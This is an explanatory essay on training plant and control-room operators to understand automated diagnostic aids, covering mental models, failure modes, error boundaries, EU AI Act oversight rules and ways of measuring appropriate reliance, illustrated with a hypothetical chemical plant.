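# Training Operators to Understand Automated Decision Aids Through Explanation

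## What it means to understand a decision aid

A decision aid is an automated system that gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals, power stations and warships use such aids. The operator is the person who uses the aid's output in live work and can accept or override it. Aids make mistakes, and operators need to notice them, which is hard after months of seeing the same aid be right. One remedy is to explain the aid to its operators, during training and for as long as they use it. Trainers often use layered explanation, which provides different levels of detail in sequence or on request. Explaining the aid is meant to give operators an accurate understanding of how it behaves and where it fails.

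### One plant, and the terms that go with it

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a pump pushes liquid through a heater and into a reactor. An operator watches flows, pressures and temperatures on a control room screen. When the readings stray from normal, a diagnostic aid displays the most likely fault, such as a failing feed pump. The operator then decides whether to switch to the spare pump, send someone to look, or do nothing.

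The operator's mental model of the aid is what she believes about how it works, what it will do next and when it will be wrong. She may believe that it relies mainly on flow, that it will diagnose a pump fault after any sharp drop in flow, and that its diagnoses are poor during start-up. These beliefs are part of her mental model even if some of them are false. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, use the term similarly, to mean a user's understanding of the system, and they judge a mental model by whether it is correct, comprehensive, coherent and useful.

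A failure mode is a recurring way in which the aid goes wrong, and the conditions that cause it. In this plant, deposits build up on the flow sensor late in a long production run, and the sensor starts to read low. The aid does not check its sensors, so it reports a pump fault even though the pump is working properly. The operator needs to know the conditions for this failure (a long run, a low flow reading, and normal pressure downstream of the pump), because "sometimes wrong about pumps" is too vague to describe it.

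Explanations can be global or local. A global explanation describes how the aid behaves in general (it compares current readings with records of past faults and names the closest match). A local explanation gives the reason for one particular output (it named the pump tonight because the flow reading fell while the heater's power stayed the same). This local explanation would still be accurate if the sensor had drifted and the diagnosis was wrong, because the flow reading did fall. The operator could recognize that the reading was false only if she already knew about the sensor.

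An operator might learn to understand a decision aid in several ways. Familiarisation covers all learning about the aid, whether through documents, practice or continued use. Onboarding is the structured training she completes before first using the aid in live work. Both aim for appropriate reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. For example, an operator advised to switch pumps does so if the pump is failing, but calls an instrument technician if the sensor has drifted. A supervisor can learn very little about appropriate reliance from how often she agrees with the aid, unless the supervisor also knows how often the aid was right.

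### Workings, prediction and trust

When an operator says she "understands" an aid, she may mean that she knows how it works inside, that she can predict what it will do, or that she trusts it. A person can have one of these without the others. An engineer at the firm that built the plant's aid knows the algorithm in detail, but he may have no idea what it will diagnose in this plant at the end of tonight's run. He may not trust it much either, because he has seen how poor the fault records are. An operator with ten years on the night shift knows nothing about the algorithm, but he has noticed that the aid tends to diagnose a pump fault towards the end of long runs, and he can predict the diagnosis before it appears. He still thinks the aid is a nuisance. His new colleague can neither describe the aid nor predict its output, but she follows its recommendations because it has been right every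 time in her first fortnight.

The night-shift man's knowledge matters most for deciding when to accept or override the aid, though knowing something about how the aid works helps a person acquire that knowledge. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* makes this point about airline pilots, who need to know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what targets it is pursuing, but not the engineering behind it. According to the paper, even this knowledge is only a framework. In the plant, it is useful for operators to know that the aid reads flow from a single sensor, but they could work for an entire career without understanding the mathematics of the matching.

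People can trust a decision aid without understanding it. *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, draws on an older model by Lee and See in which trust can grow from how a system makes people feel, from its resemblance to something familiar, or from a grasp of its reasoning. Only the last requires a decent mental model. Control room operators may trust an aid just because it phrases its diagnoses the way a senior engineer would.

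### Errors of commission and omission

Misplaced trust leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice, such as shutting down a healthy pump that the aid wrongly identified as faulty. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, if the aid gives no alert while a heater slowly clogs, the operator may overlook a temperature trend that has been on her screen for an hour.

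Complacency means checking the aid's output less than the task requires, whether or not errors result. An operator who stops checking during a week when the aid happens to be right is complacent but makes no errors. Commission errors can also occur without complacency, since an operator may look at the pressure gauge, misread it, and agree with the aid in good faith.

The difference between the two errors matters for training because a local explanation accompanies an output, and in an omission error there is no output to explain. If the aid has no category for clogged heaters, the operator has to know that beforehand, from a global explanation or from experience.

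### Where the idea came from

In the 1980s, psychologists studied people's mental models of machines partly by asking them to think aloud while they used a device. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. Around the same time, developers of expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules, tried to make these programs explain their reasoning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim of this first generation as putting a program's internal goals and strategies into words. The explanation was usually a trace of the rules the program had applied, and it was often much longer than users wanted to read.

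The practical concern came from aviation. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots used the flight management system, the cockpit computer that follows a route and altitude profile the crew enters. In an earlier survey by Wiener, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots, asking for actual incidents. Only 135 replied, so the answers cannot show how common such surprises were. In one incident, controllers had told a crew to level off lower than planned, and the crew never changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where it should have begun descending, with every relevant system engaged,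 while its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots.

The same researchers then put 20 experienced pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with events that tested their knowledge of the system. The pilots could make it work in standard situations, but gaps in their knowledge appeared in unusual ones. Experience alone does not seem to close such gaps. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour, and the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the cases. How well the pilots did was unrelated to their flight experience or their experience with automation. However, a flight management system flies the aircraft, whereas a decision aid only advises, so the plant operator does not face all of the pilots' difficulty in tracking what the machine was doing.

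Machine learning then made the problem harder, because a learned model contains no rules that anyone can read. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to its retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The agency wanted systems that could explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven teams that built explainable systems, with test problems that included the strategy game StarCraft II, and a twelfth that worked on the psychology of explanation. It lists "When do you fail?" among the questions that a user should be able to answer, and plant operators have the same question about their decision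 aids.

### The chain that training relies on

Hoffman and colleagues' account of how explanation works has become the standard justification for explaining aids to operators. It has three steps, any of which can fail: explanation improves the operator's mental model, the better mental model improves her decisions to accept or override the aid, and those decisions improve outcomes, which in the plant means fewer needless shutdowns and fewer missed faults. Hoffman and colleagues present this account as a hypothesis, and they warn against taking good performance as proof of a good mental model without checking.

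An explanation does not always improve a trainee's understanding. It may be wrong, or correct but too long to absorb. Hoffman and colleagues add that explanations can suppress curiosity and so reinforce a flawed model, and that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. A trainee may therefore find an explanation clear without understanding the system. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites a study where the order in which people saw the system's correct and mistaken outputs affected their mental models more than explanations did. Developers often do not test whether explanations improve understanding, an omission that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have criticised in a field that claims to support human decisions.

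The second link, from a better mental model to better performance, is less certain than it looks. Earlier studies disagree about whether it holds, although *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* concludes that the literature shows a correlation overall. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) show how the link can fail. They had 48 people write a job application letter with a writing assistant that offered sentences to accept or ignore. Half first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked internally. The researchers had planted a language error in two of every five suggestions.

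The second group did better on questions about how the assistant works, but accepted more of the flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters and handed in letters with more errors (a moderate effect, d = 0.67). The acceptance result comes from an exploratory analysis without correction for multiple comparisons. The second group also happened to include fewer native English speakers, though the researchers found no sign that language background accounted for the difference. They tentatively attribute the results to overtrust. A simpler explanation may be that the longer video taught people how the assistant generates and filters its suggestions, but not when those suggestions go wrong, which is missing from the video's listed contents.

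As for the third link, a correct decision can still come too late, or there may be no spare pump to switch to. An operator may rightly reject the aid's diagnosis but replace it with a worse one. Checking also takes time and attention from the rest of the plant. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek presented DARPA's summary of its user studies, which had 12,700 participants. According to the summary, people preferred aids that explained themselves, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations also helped more when the AI was incorrect, which is what an operator would want. However, the summary gives no effect sizes, and 10,800 of the participants worked through the experiments unsupervised, in conditions very different from those of a trained crew in a control room.

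Explanation can also increase trust without changing the operator's mental model of the aid. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations increased trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they gave the person no substantive new information. The operator then accepts more of the aid's advice, both good and bad.

### Live displays and explanations for later

If explanation works by building a mental model, it matters when the operator receives it. The National Academies divide the transparency of an AI system into display transparency and explainability. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of situation awareness. In the plant, a panel showing which sensors the aid is using and its confidence level would serve this purpose. Explainability provides information afterwards on the logic, process or factors behind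 an action or recommendation, such as a review after the shift of why the aid attributed the problem to the pump.

The committee expects people to base decisions mainly on the live display when time is short, with explanations mostly improving the mental models they bring to later situations. If there is time to read and think, both can affect the current decision. The committee presents this as its opinion, but it is reasonable, since an operator with alarms sounding cannot absorb a long explanation.

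The boundary is less clear in practice. The report describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which a live display showed progressively more about an automated agent. Adding the agent's reasoning raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty raised them by a further 2% and 14%. So a live screen can show some reasoning, and that reasoning can help people reject bad advice before they decide.

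How much of the explanation belongs in live displays remains in dispute. One side argues that because systems that learn can change after operators are trained, operators' mental models will often be out of date, and live displays must provide the missing information. The other side argues that people under pressure have no attention to spare for judging an AI system, so the explanation has to come in training and briefings beforehand or in debriefings afterwards. The committee left this as a research question to be settled separately for each kind of operation and degree of time pressure.

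## Deciding what operators must be able to predict

Someone first has to decide what an explanation should tell the operator, whether it is given in a classroom or on a live screen. The natural starting point is the developer's test results, which record the aid's answer and the correct answer for many past cases. Developers often reduce these results to a single accuracy figure, which is of little use in a control room because an operator who knows that the aid is right 85% of the time still does not know whether to doubt the diagnosis in front of her.

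### From test results to a training list

Suppose the developer of the plant's aid tests it on 2,000 past cases in which engineers later established the true cause. (All the plant's numbers in this section are invented.) The aid is right in 1,700 of them, or 85%. It makes 75 errors in the 1,500 ordinary cases and 225 errors in the other 500, in which the flow sensor had drifted. Drift cases are a quarter of the total but produce three quarters of the errors, so the trainer starts with them.

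"The sensor has drifted" cannot go on the training list as it stands, because the operator cannot see drift. The engineers found it afterwards by recalibrating the sensor. She can see a long run, a low flow reading and normal pressure downstream of the pump. The trainer has to regroup the cases by those signs and count again, including the cases the aid got right. If the aid does as well when the signs are present as when they are absent, the signs are useless as a warning. He should also check the result on fresh cases, since anyone who tries enough combinations of conditions will find one where the aid did badly by chance.

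He can then write the failure mode as a rule of the form "when X, expect Y, so do Z". One such rule is "When a run is long, flow reads low and downstream pressure is normal, expect a pump-fault diagnosis that is wrong almost half the time, so diagnose the problem yourself and ask for a sensor check." For an omission error, the rule could be "When the heater's outlet temperature falls slowly over an hour, expect no alert, so check the heater for clogging." X has to be visible to the operator, Y is a prediction that a trainer can test, and Z has to be something the operator can do during her shift.

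The training can leave out much of what the tests reveal. Perhaps 30 of the 75 errors in ordinary cases confuse a worn bearing with a worn impeller, the rotating part that moves the liquid. The operator switches to the spare pump either way, so she doesn't need to know about this confusion, though the maintenance crew may want to. If other errors occur only when a data packet arrives late, she can't notice the delay, so the developer has to fix the fault or add a warning to the screen.

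In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) propose similar criteria for "behavior descriptions", statements of how an AI performs on a particular group of cases. A description should be actionable, simple and significant, and they count a behavior as significant if it is common or has serious consequences. By that standard, a failure that appeared twice in 2,000 tests would stay on the plant's list if it could damage the reactor. They also explain why developers don't fix every failure they find. Retraining a model to remove one failure often creates others, and the extra data may be expensive or hard to get.

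None of these rules describes the aid's algorithm, because operators don't need to know it, just as pilots don't need to know the engineering behind their automation. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* offers weak support for teaching operators how the aid behaves instead. In a large online study, people who won more often with an AI partner estimated its abilities more accurately, but they may have learned about the agent by winning rather than won because they understood it.

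### Why some errors are easier to learn

The error boundary is the line between the cases the aid gets right and those it gets wrong, described in features an operator can see. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it formally as a function *f* that takes a case *x* and the aid's output *h(x)* and returns "true" if that output is correct and "false" if it isn't. The decision boundary instead separates cases by the aid's answer, which in the plant might be a pump fault or a valve fault. The error boundary separates the correct pump diagnoses from the incorrect ones.

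The operator's mental model of the boundary is another function, *m*, which she uses to decide whether to trust the aid in a given case. Its input is *x′*, the features available to her, which may differ from those the aid uses. Two cases that differ in the aid's features may look identical on her screen, and its errors will then seem random to her. She may also have information that the aid lacks, such as that a fitter worked on the valve yesterday.

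Bansal and colleagues tested whether people learn a boundary more easily when a short rule describes it, when the errors follow that rule consistently, and when each case has few features. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin advised them on whether each object was defective. Workers could accept the advice or press "Compute", which always produced the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and Compute earned nothing, so accepting paid off only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so workers could learn when Marvin was wrong but not how to judge the objects themselves. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove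 careless ones.

On average, workers came closer to the best possible score as they played, but the learning could be indirect. Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on several small blue ones before she learned to override those too. She made another mistake on a small red circle before she began to treat all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came in about the first 45 rounds.

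Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of two features (red and square, for instance) than when it failed on either of two such combinations. Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. When the number of features was fixed, though, scores rose as the single combination gained more parts, which the researchers attribute to the errors becoming more specific. So "long run, low flow, normal pressure" may be an easier rule to use than "long run" alone, which would send the operator to check many correct diagnoses.

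It also mattered how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. In some conditions Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and always right about the rest. Workers' choices still improved over time, although in the 70% condition fewer than half of them trusted Marvin in many of the rounds when it was right. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, the share of workers choosing correctly stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may partly explain that result, because accepting Marvin's advice on objects outside the rule earned an average of only 1 cent per object, so a worker who gave up on Marvin and pressed Compute every time lost very little.

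The plant's aid also errs on both sides of the boundary, in 45% of drift cases and 5% of ordinary ones. If the game's result carries over to the plant, operators will be slow to discover the drift problem from experience, which is a reason to tell them about it. But the game did not test whether telling people helps. Its workers had no explanation and learned from immediate feedback, whereas a plant operator may wait days to hear what was wrong with the pump. Operators may find the boundary easy to remember once a trainer has stated it, even if it is hard to discover. *Navigating AI Errors (2026)*, published in July, still reports little prior research comparing different patterns of AI error.

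A plant that has not yet bought its aid can also use the findings to choose one. Bansal and colleagues recommend the model with the more consistent errors when two models have similar accuracy. They also argue that a slightly less accurate model can be worth having if people can tell when it fails.

### What the knowledge is worth

Before devoting a day to training on sensor drift, the trainer can estimate how much the training would improve decisions. Suppose an operator working without the aid diagnoses 75% of cases correctly, whether or not the sensor has drifted. Overriding the aid here means setting aside its advice and making her own diagnosis.

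| What the operator does | Right in ordinary cases (75% of all) | Right in drift cases (25% of all) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follows the aid | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| Overrides it whenever the sensor has drifted | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Overrides it in the 60% of drift cases she spots | 95% | 67% | 88% |

The 67% in the last row is her accuracy across all drift cases. She spots 60% of them and is right on 75% of those. In the other 40%, she follows the aid and is right 55% of the time. Spotting every drift case would raise her overall accuracy by five percentage points, and spotting 60% of them raises it by three.

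These figures hold only if she never suspects drift when the sensor is fine. Each time she overrides the aid in an ordinary case, her chance of being right falls from 95% to 75%, and ordinary cases are three times as common as drift cases. If she spots 60% of drift cases but also wrongly suspects drift in 20% of ordinary ones, her overall accuracy drops back to 85%, the same as if she had always followed the aid. A trainer could easily produce that result by teaching only that the aid is unreliable when sensors drift, and not the signs of a healthy sensor.

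The gain also depends on the operator being more accurate than the aid when she overrides it. If she were right in only 55% of drift cases, spotting every one would not improve overall accuracy. This is why the "so do Z" instruction matters. If promptly checking the sensor raised her accuracy in drift cases to 90%, overriding the aid in all of them would raise overall accuracy to almost 94%.

Cabrera and colleagues' experiment shows how much can depend on Z. They recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some also saw descriptions of the AI's behavior, such as a statement that it was 20% accurate for this type of case. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on about 95% of 20 general items, but on only 40% and 20% of two groups of five items where it had known problems. The descriptions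 appeared on those two groups. The researchers used mock AI answers so that they could control the error rate.

On the reviews, people who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The gain on the birds was borderline (0 to 16 points). There was no difference on the satellite images, about 90% of which people could already label correctly by themselves. The comparison that matters most to a trainer whose operators will have the aid anyway is between the AI's answers with and without descriptions, and adding descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

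The results for the problem groups are more informative. With two similar species of woodpecker, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than those without it, and the descriptions removed the harm. People could tell the birds apart once they knew they should look. With the reviews, the descriptions did not significantly improve results on the items they described. Cabrera and colleagues think that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People working alone were right about only 56% of reviews. Yet there were only two possible answers, so anyone told that the AI was 20% accurate could have reversed its answer and been right 80% of the time. Evidently people need more than an accuracy figure to know what to do. The plant's aid chooses among many faults, so its operators could not simply reverse its answer, and the training list has to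 give them an action.

### When there is no rule to teach

All of this assumes that the aid's errors follow some pattern. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe a system for which this assumption failed. As part of DARPA's explainable AI programme, they trained an agent to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent learned by trial and error from its score, and it played about as well as a person. It would approach an enemy and turn away at the last moment, which looked like strategy.

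The team wanted explanations of the form "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have kept going". To produce these, they had to know what the agent would do if one feature of the game changed. Its reactions to such changes were inconsistent, and after much debugging they began to suspect the agent instead of their explanation software. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere. The agent's score fell sharply every time, although removing enemies should have made the game easier. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule for choosing them. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, and who has no idea what he would do in a different scene.

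They conclude that the agent's actions were fundamentally unexplainable, which is slightly too strong. "It has memorised its moves and fails outside familiar situations" is a good global explanation, but it does not help an operator, because she cannot see where familiar situations end. One of the changes that ruined the agent's play, a visited patch of board, also occurs in ordinary play.

Other learning methods were also brittle, but to different degrees. After training on 10,000 variants of the game CoinRun, an algorithm called PPO2 succeeded on 90% of new variants, compared with 80% for DQN, the method behind the Amidar agent. In a simulated pole-balancing task, PPO kept the pole up for 500 steps in 92% of tests and DQN in 82%. A third algorithm, MuZero, planned only 50 steps ahead. It did best up to that point but came between the other two over the full 500 steps. A person could learn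 a limit like that. In a later StarCraft study, the team gave agents rules for when to fail, based on conditions players could observe.

A developer would need to test a diagnostic aid separately from a game agent, but could use the same method of changing something that should not affect the diagnosis and checking whether the diagnosis changes. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2018)* describes systematic ways of doing this in Amidar, such as letting an agent play for 100 to 900 steps, making it take 10 or 20 random actions, and then handing back control. It also describes using a modified version of the game to start agents in situations they had never met in training. For the plant, the developer could replay old cases with slightly different temperatures, or begin them halfway through a run. If the diagnoses change erratically, the trainer cannot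 tell operators under what conditions to expect a particular diagnosis. The plant should then have the aid retrained or restrict it to conditions in which it has proved stable.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this work a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its relevant capacities and limitations. They must also be able to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output, which the act calls automation bias. They must be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

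The plant's training list would be a reasonable way to convey the aid's limitations, but Article 14 does not require one or set a test of whether anyone has understood them. Awareness of automation bias is also a much weaker requirement than knowing when to doubt the aid. An operator could define automation bias and still accept every false pump diagnosis at the end of a long run.

As of October 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates. For the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include critical infrastructure, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027. The previous date for these uses was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI that is high-risk because of its role in products under EU safety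 legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The pump aid may fall outside Article 14. Some systems count as high-risk because they are safety components, and under the amending law a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely to assist users or optimise performance do not qualify. The provider determines the intended purpose, so the same pump diagnosis could count as a safety function in one supplier's product and as user assistance in another's. The act's general duty on AI literacy already applies more widely, but the amendment softened it. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's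 AI literacy, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

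## Measuring an operator's mental model

There is no legal test of operators' understanding to follow, so the plant's trainer has to design his own. He should give it both before and after training. An operator who has worked with the aid for a year already has beliefs about it, and a good score after training means little if she could have got it beforehand. The second test needs new cases of similar difficulty, because people remember the old ones.

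Hoffman and colleagues list eleven ways of finding out what someone believes about a system. They recommend using more than one, because people who do well on one task may do badly on another. They cite a study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better. Four methods suit the plant: the trainee can predict the aid's output, predict whether it will be right, explain its behaviour aloud, or choose whether to accept its advice.

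### Predicting what the aid will do

The trainer shows the trainee the readings from a past case, hides the aid's diagnosis and asks the trainee to predict it. Hoffman and colleagues call this a quick window into a mental model. They advise asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, and using both typical and unusual cases. The reason matters because two trainees may both predict that the aid diagnosed a pump fault at the end of a long run, one because she knows the aid relies on a drifting sensor and the other because she thinks the pump is failing.

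A trainee can also score well without knowing anything about the aid. In the invented test results, the aid was right in 85% of past cases, so a perfect diagnostician who had never seen it could predict 85% of its outputs by working out the true fault each time. To find out what she knows about the aid, the trainer has to include plenty of cases in which the aid was wrong. He can take them from the training list, along with similar cases in which it was right.

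Even then, a correct prediction does not reveal whether the trainee would believe the diagnosis.

### Predicting whether the aid is right

The trainer tests knowledge of the error boundary directly by showing the trainee the readings with the aid's diagnosis and asking her to flag the diagnosis if she thinks it is wrong. Suppose the test has 40 diagnoses, 20 right and 20 wrong, in random order. The two trainees below are invented.

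| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses flagged (hits) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Right diagnoses flagged (false alarms) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct judgements overall | 30 of 40 (75%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| d′ | 1.37 | 0.44 |

B caught more errors than A, but she flagged almost every diagnosis. She would have easily outscored A on a test with only wrong diagnoses, even though she distrusts the aid in general and has little idea of when it fails.

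Hoffman and colleagues suggest counting hits, misses and false alarms. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), from signal detection theory, combines these counts into one number. The theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to raise an alarm. It treats each diagnosis as arousing some suspicion in the trainee, who flags it when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she understands the aid, wrong diagnoses will usually arouse more suspicion than right ones, with some overlap. The theory also assumes that her suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of diagnosis, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that she cannot tell wrong diagnoses from right ones.

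The trainer can work out this distance from how often she raises a flag. A flagged 70% of the wrong diagnoses, and 70% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.524 standard deviations below its peak, so that is where her threshold sits on the curve for wrong diagnoses. She flagged 20% of the right ones, which puts the same threshold 0.842 above the peak of the other curve. The peaks are therefore 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.366 apart, or about 1.37. B's threshold is so low that it lies below both peaks, by 1.282 for wrong diagnoses and 0.842 for right ones. Her peaks are only 1.282 − 0.842 = 0.44 apart. The general formula is:

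d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, which any spreadsheet can do. Because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, a common correction adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total number of cases. With this correction, a trainee who flagged all 40 diagnoses would get a d′ of 0, even though she caught every error.

B's approach would perform poorly in the plant, where only 15 diagnoses in 100 are wrong. If she flagged at the same rates there, she would catch 13 or 14 of those errors but also flag 68 correct diagnoses. About 17% of her flags would be justified, compared with 15% if she flagged diagnoses at random and 38% for A.

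But forty cases is a small test. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 for A and from about −0.5 to 1.4 for B. The trainer can't be sure from one test that A understands the aid better than B, although the average of a whole class is more reliable. Some experimenters use much shorter tests, such as a three-question quiz in a study based on a surveillance game.

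A high d′ can also come from skill at diagnosis, since a trainee who finds the true fault herself will notice when the aid disagrees. Comparing scores from before and after training helps separate this skill from understanding of the aid, because the skill contributes to both scores. The trainer should also look at which errors each trainee missed, since one trainee may have caught every false pump diagnosis and none of the others. Having trainees flag wrong diagnoses cannot test for omission errors, so the trainer also needs to include cases in which the aid gave no alert and ask whether anything is wrong with the plant.

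### Checking how sure the trainee is

The confidence ratings provide another score. After each judgement, the trainee says how likely she is to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Her calibration is the gap between her average confidence and her accuracy, written as a negative number so that higher is better:

calibration = −|mean confidence − accuracy|

A perfect score is 0. Trainee A was right in 75% of her judgements. If her average confidence was 90%, her calibration is −|0.90 − 0.75| = −0.15. The score does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the trainer should record that she was overconfident.

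A trainee can be well calibrated without understanding the aid. If B's average confidence was 60%, only five points above her accuracy of 55%, she is better calibrated than A because she knows she is mostly guessing. The average can also hide two opposite mistakes. A trainee who is overconfident when the sensor has drifted and underconfident by the same amount in ordinary cases could get a perfect score, so the trainer should calculate calibration separately for each kind of case.

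### Explaining the aid aloud

Flags and ratings do not show why a trainee thinks a diagnosis is wrong. To find out, the trainer can ask her to explain the aid as if to a new colleague, or to talk through a case while watching a replay. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether she can imagine situations where the system would give wrong answers. This is a good question to ask before training because it does not hint at sensor drift.

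To score an answer, they break an expert's explanation into its concepts, the relations between them and its complete statements, and count how many of each the user mentions. Their three-sentence explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six statements. The resulting percentages indicate how complete the user's explanation is but don't count any false beliefs she adds, such as that the plant's aid checks its own sensors. The trainer should record those separately. He should also base the model answer on the training list. If the aid's developer wrote the model answer, the night-shift operator who predicts the aid so well would score close to zero, because he knows nothing about the algorithm.

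People cannot always put what they know into words, and interviews take a long time to transcribe and analyse. Hoffman and colleagues suggest interviewing a representative group of 10 to 12 people. If those with better mental models also perform better, later studies might measure performance alone. Some other exercises are quicker. In ShadowBox Lite, the user reads a proposed explanation, lists its good and bad points, and compares her list with an expert's. In another exercise, she looks for deliberate mistakes in an explanation. The plant's trainer might add the false claim that the aid ignores any sensor that has drifted.

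Explaining something also helps people learn it, so an interview before training already teaches trainees a little. Trainers should hold it after the prediction tests so that it does not raise those scores. During practice, they can use a checklist from the same paper, on which users tick their reasons for requesting an explanation, such as being surprised by the AI's action. If the same pump diagnosis surprises several trainees, they probably share a gap in their mental models.

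### Accepting or overriding planted errors

The last method is the closest to live work. The trainee decides what to do about each diagnosis without knowing which cases the trainer chose because the aid was wrong. This can reveal that a trainee recognises a doubtful diagnosis but accepts it anyway because she does not know what else to do, as seems to have happened with the fake hotel reviews in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment.

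A correct decision can still come from a poor mental model. A trainee may accept a correct diagnosis only because she had already reached it herself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review ways of dealing with this problem. Most of the studies they cover asked people to decide twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can then concentrate on cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong:

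- Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the AI's correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps her answer when the AI is wrong.

Suppose a trainee switches to the aid's answer in 8 of the 10 cases where she was wrong and the aid was right, but keeps her own answer in only 3 of the 10 where she was right and the aid was wrong. Her scores are 0.8 and 0.3. She probably defers to the aid whether or not it is right.

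Asking a trainee to decide before she sees the aid's diagnosis may itself improve her final decision. Designers use this technique, called cognitive forcing, to make people think before they see advice, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. A trainee might therefore do better in the test than in the control room, where the diagnosis may appear before she has formed her own. The trainer can check for this by showing the diagnosis from the start in some cases.

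The review also describes current practice in 22 studies, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. The reviewers selected these from 729 search results because each measured appropriate reliance objectively. Sixteen measured the accuracy of people's final decisions, which does not show whether they could tell good advice from bad. Thirteen measured over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, but only eight measured under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. Trainee B would score very well in a study that measured only over-reliance. Practice across the field is probably weaker, because the reviewers excluded studies that only counted how often people agreed with the AI or changed their minds.

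The choice of participants is a bigger problem for anyone who trains operators. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also found little research on how reliance changes over time, so the measures have rarely been tested on people who know both their job and their aid well.

### When trainees only feel that they understand

Twenty of the studies also asked people to rate, for example, how confident they were, how much they trusted the AI or how well they understood its advice. Such questions are easy to add to an end-of-course feedback form, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that the answers do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

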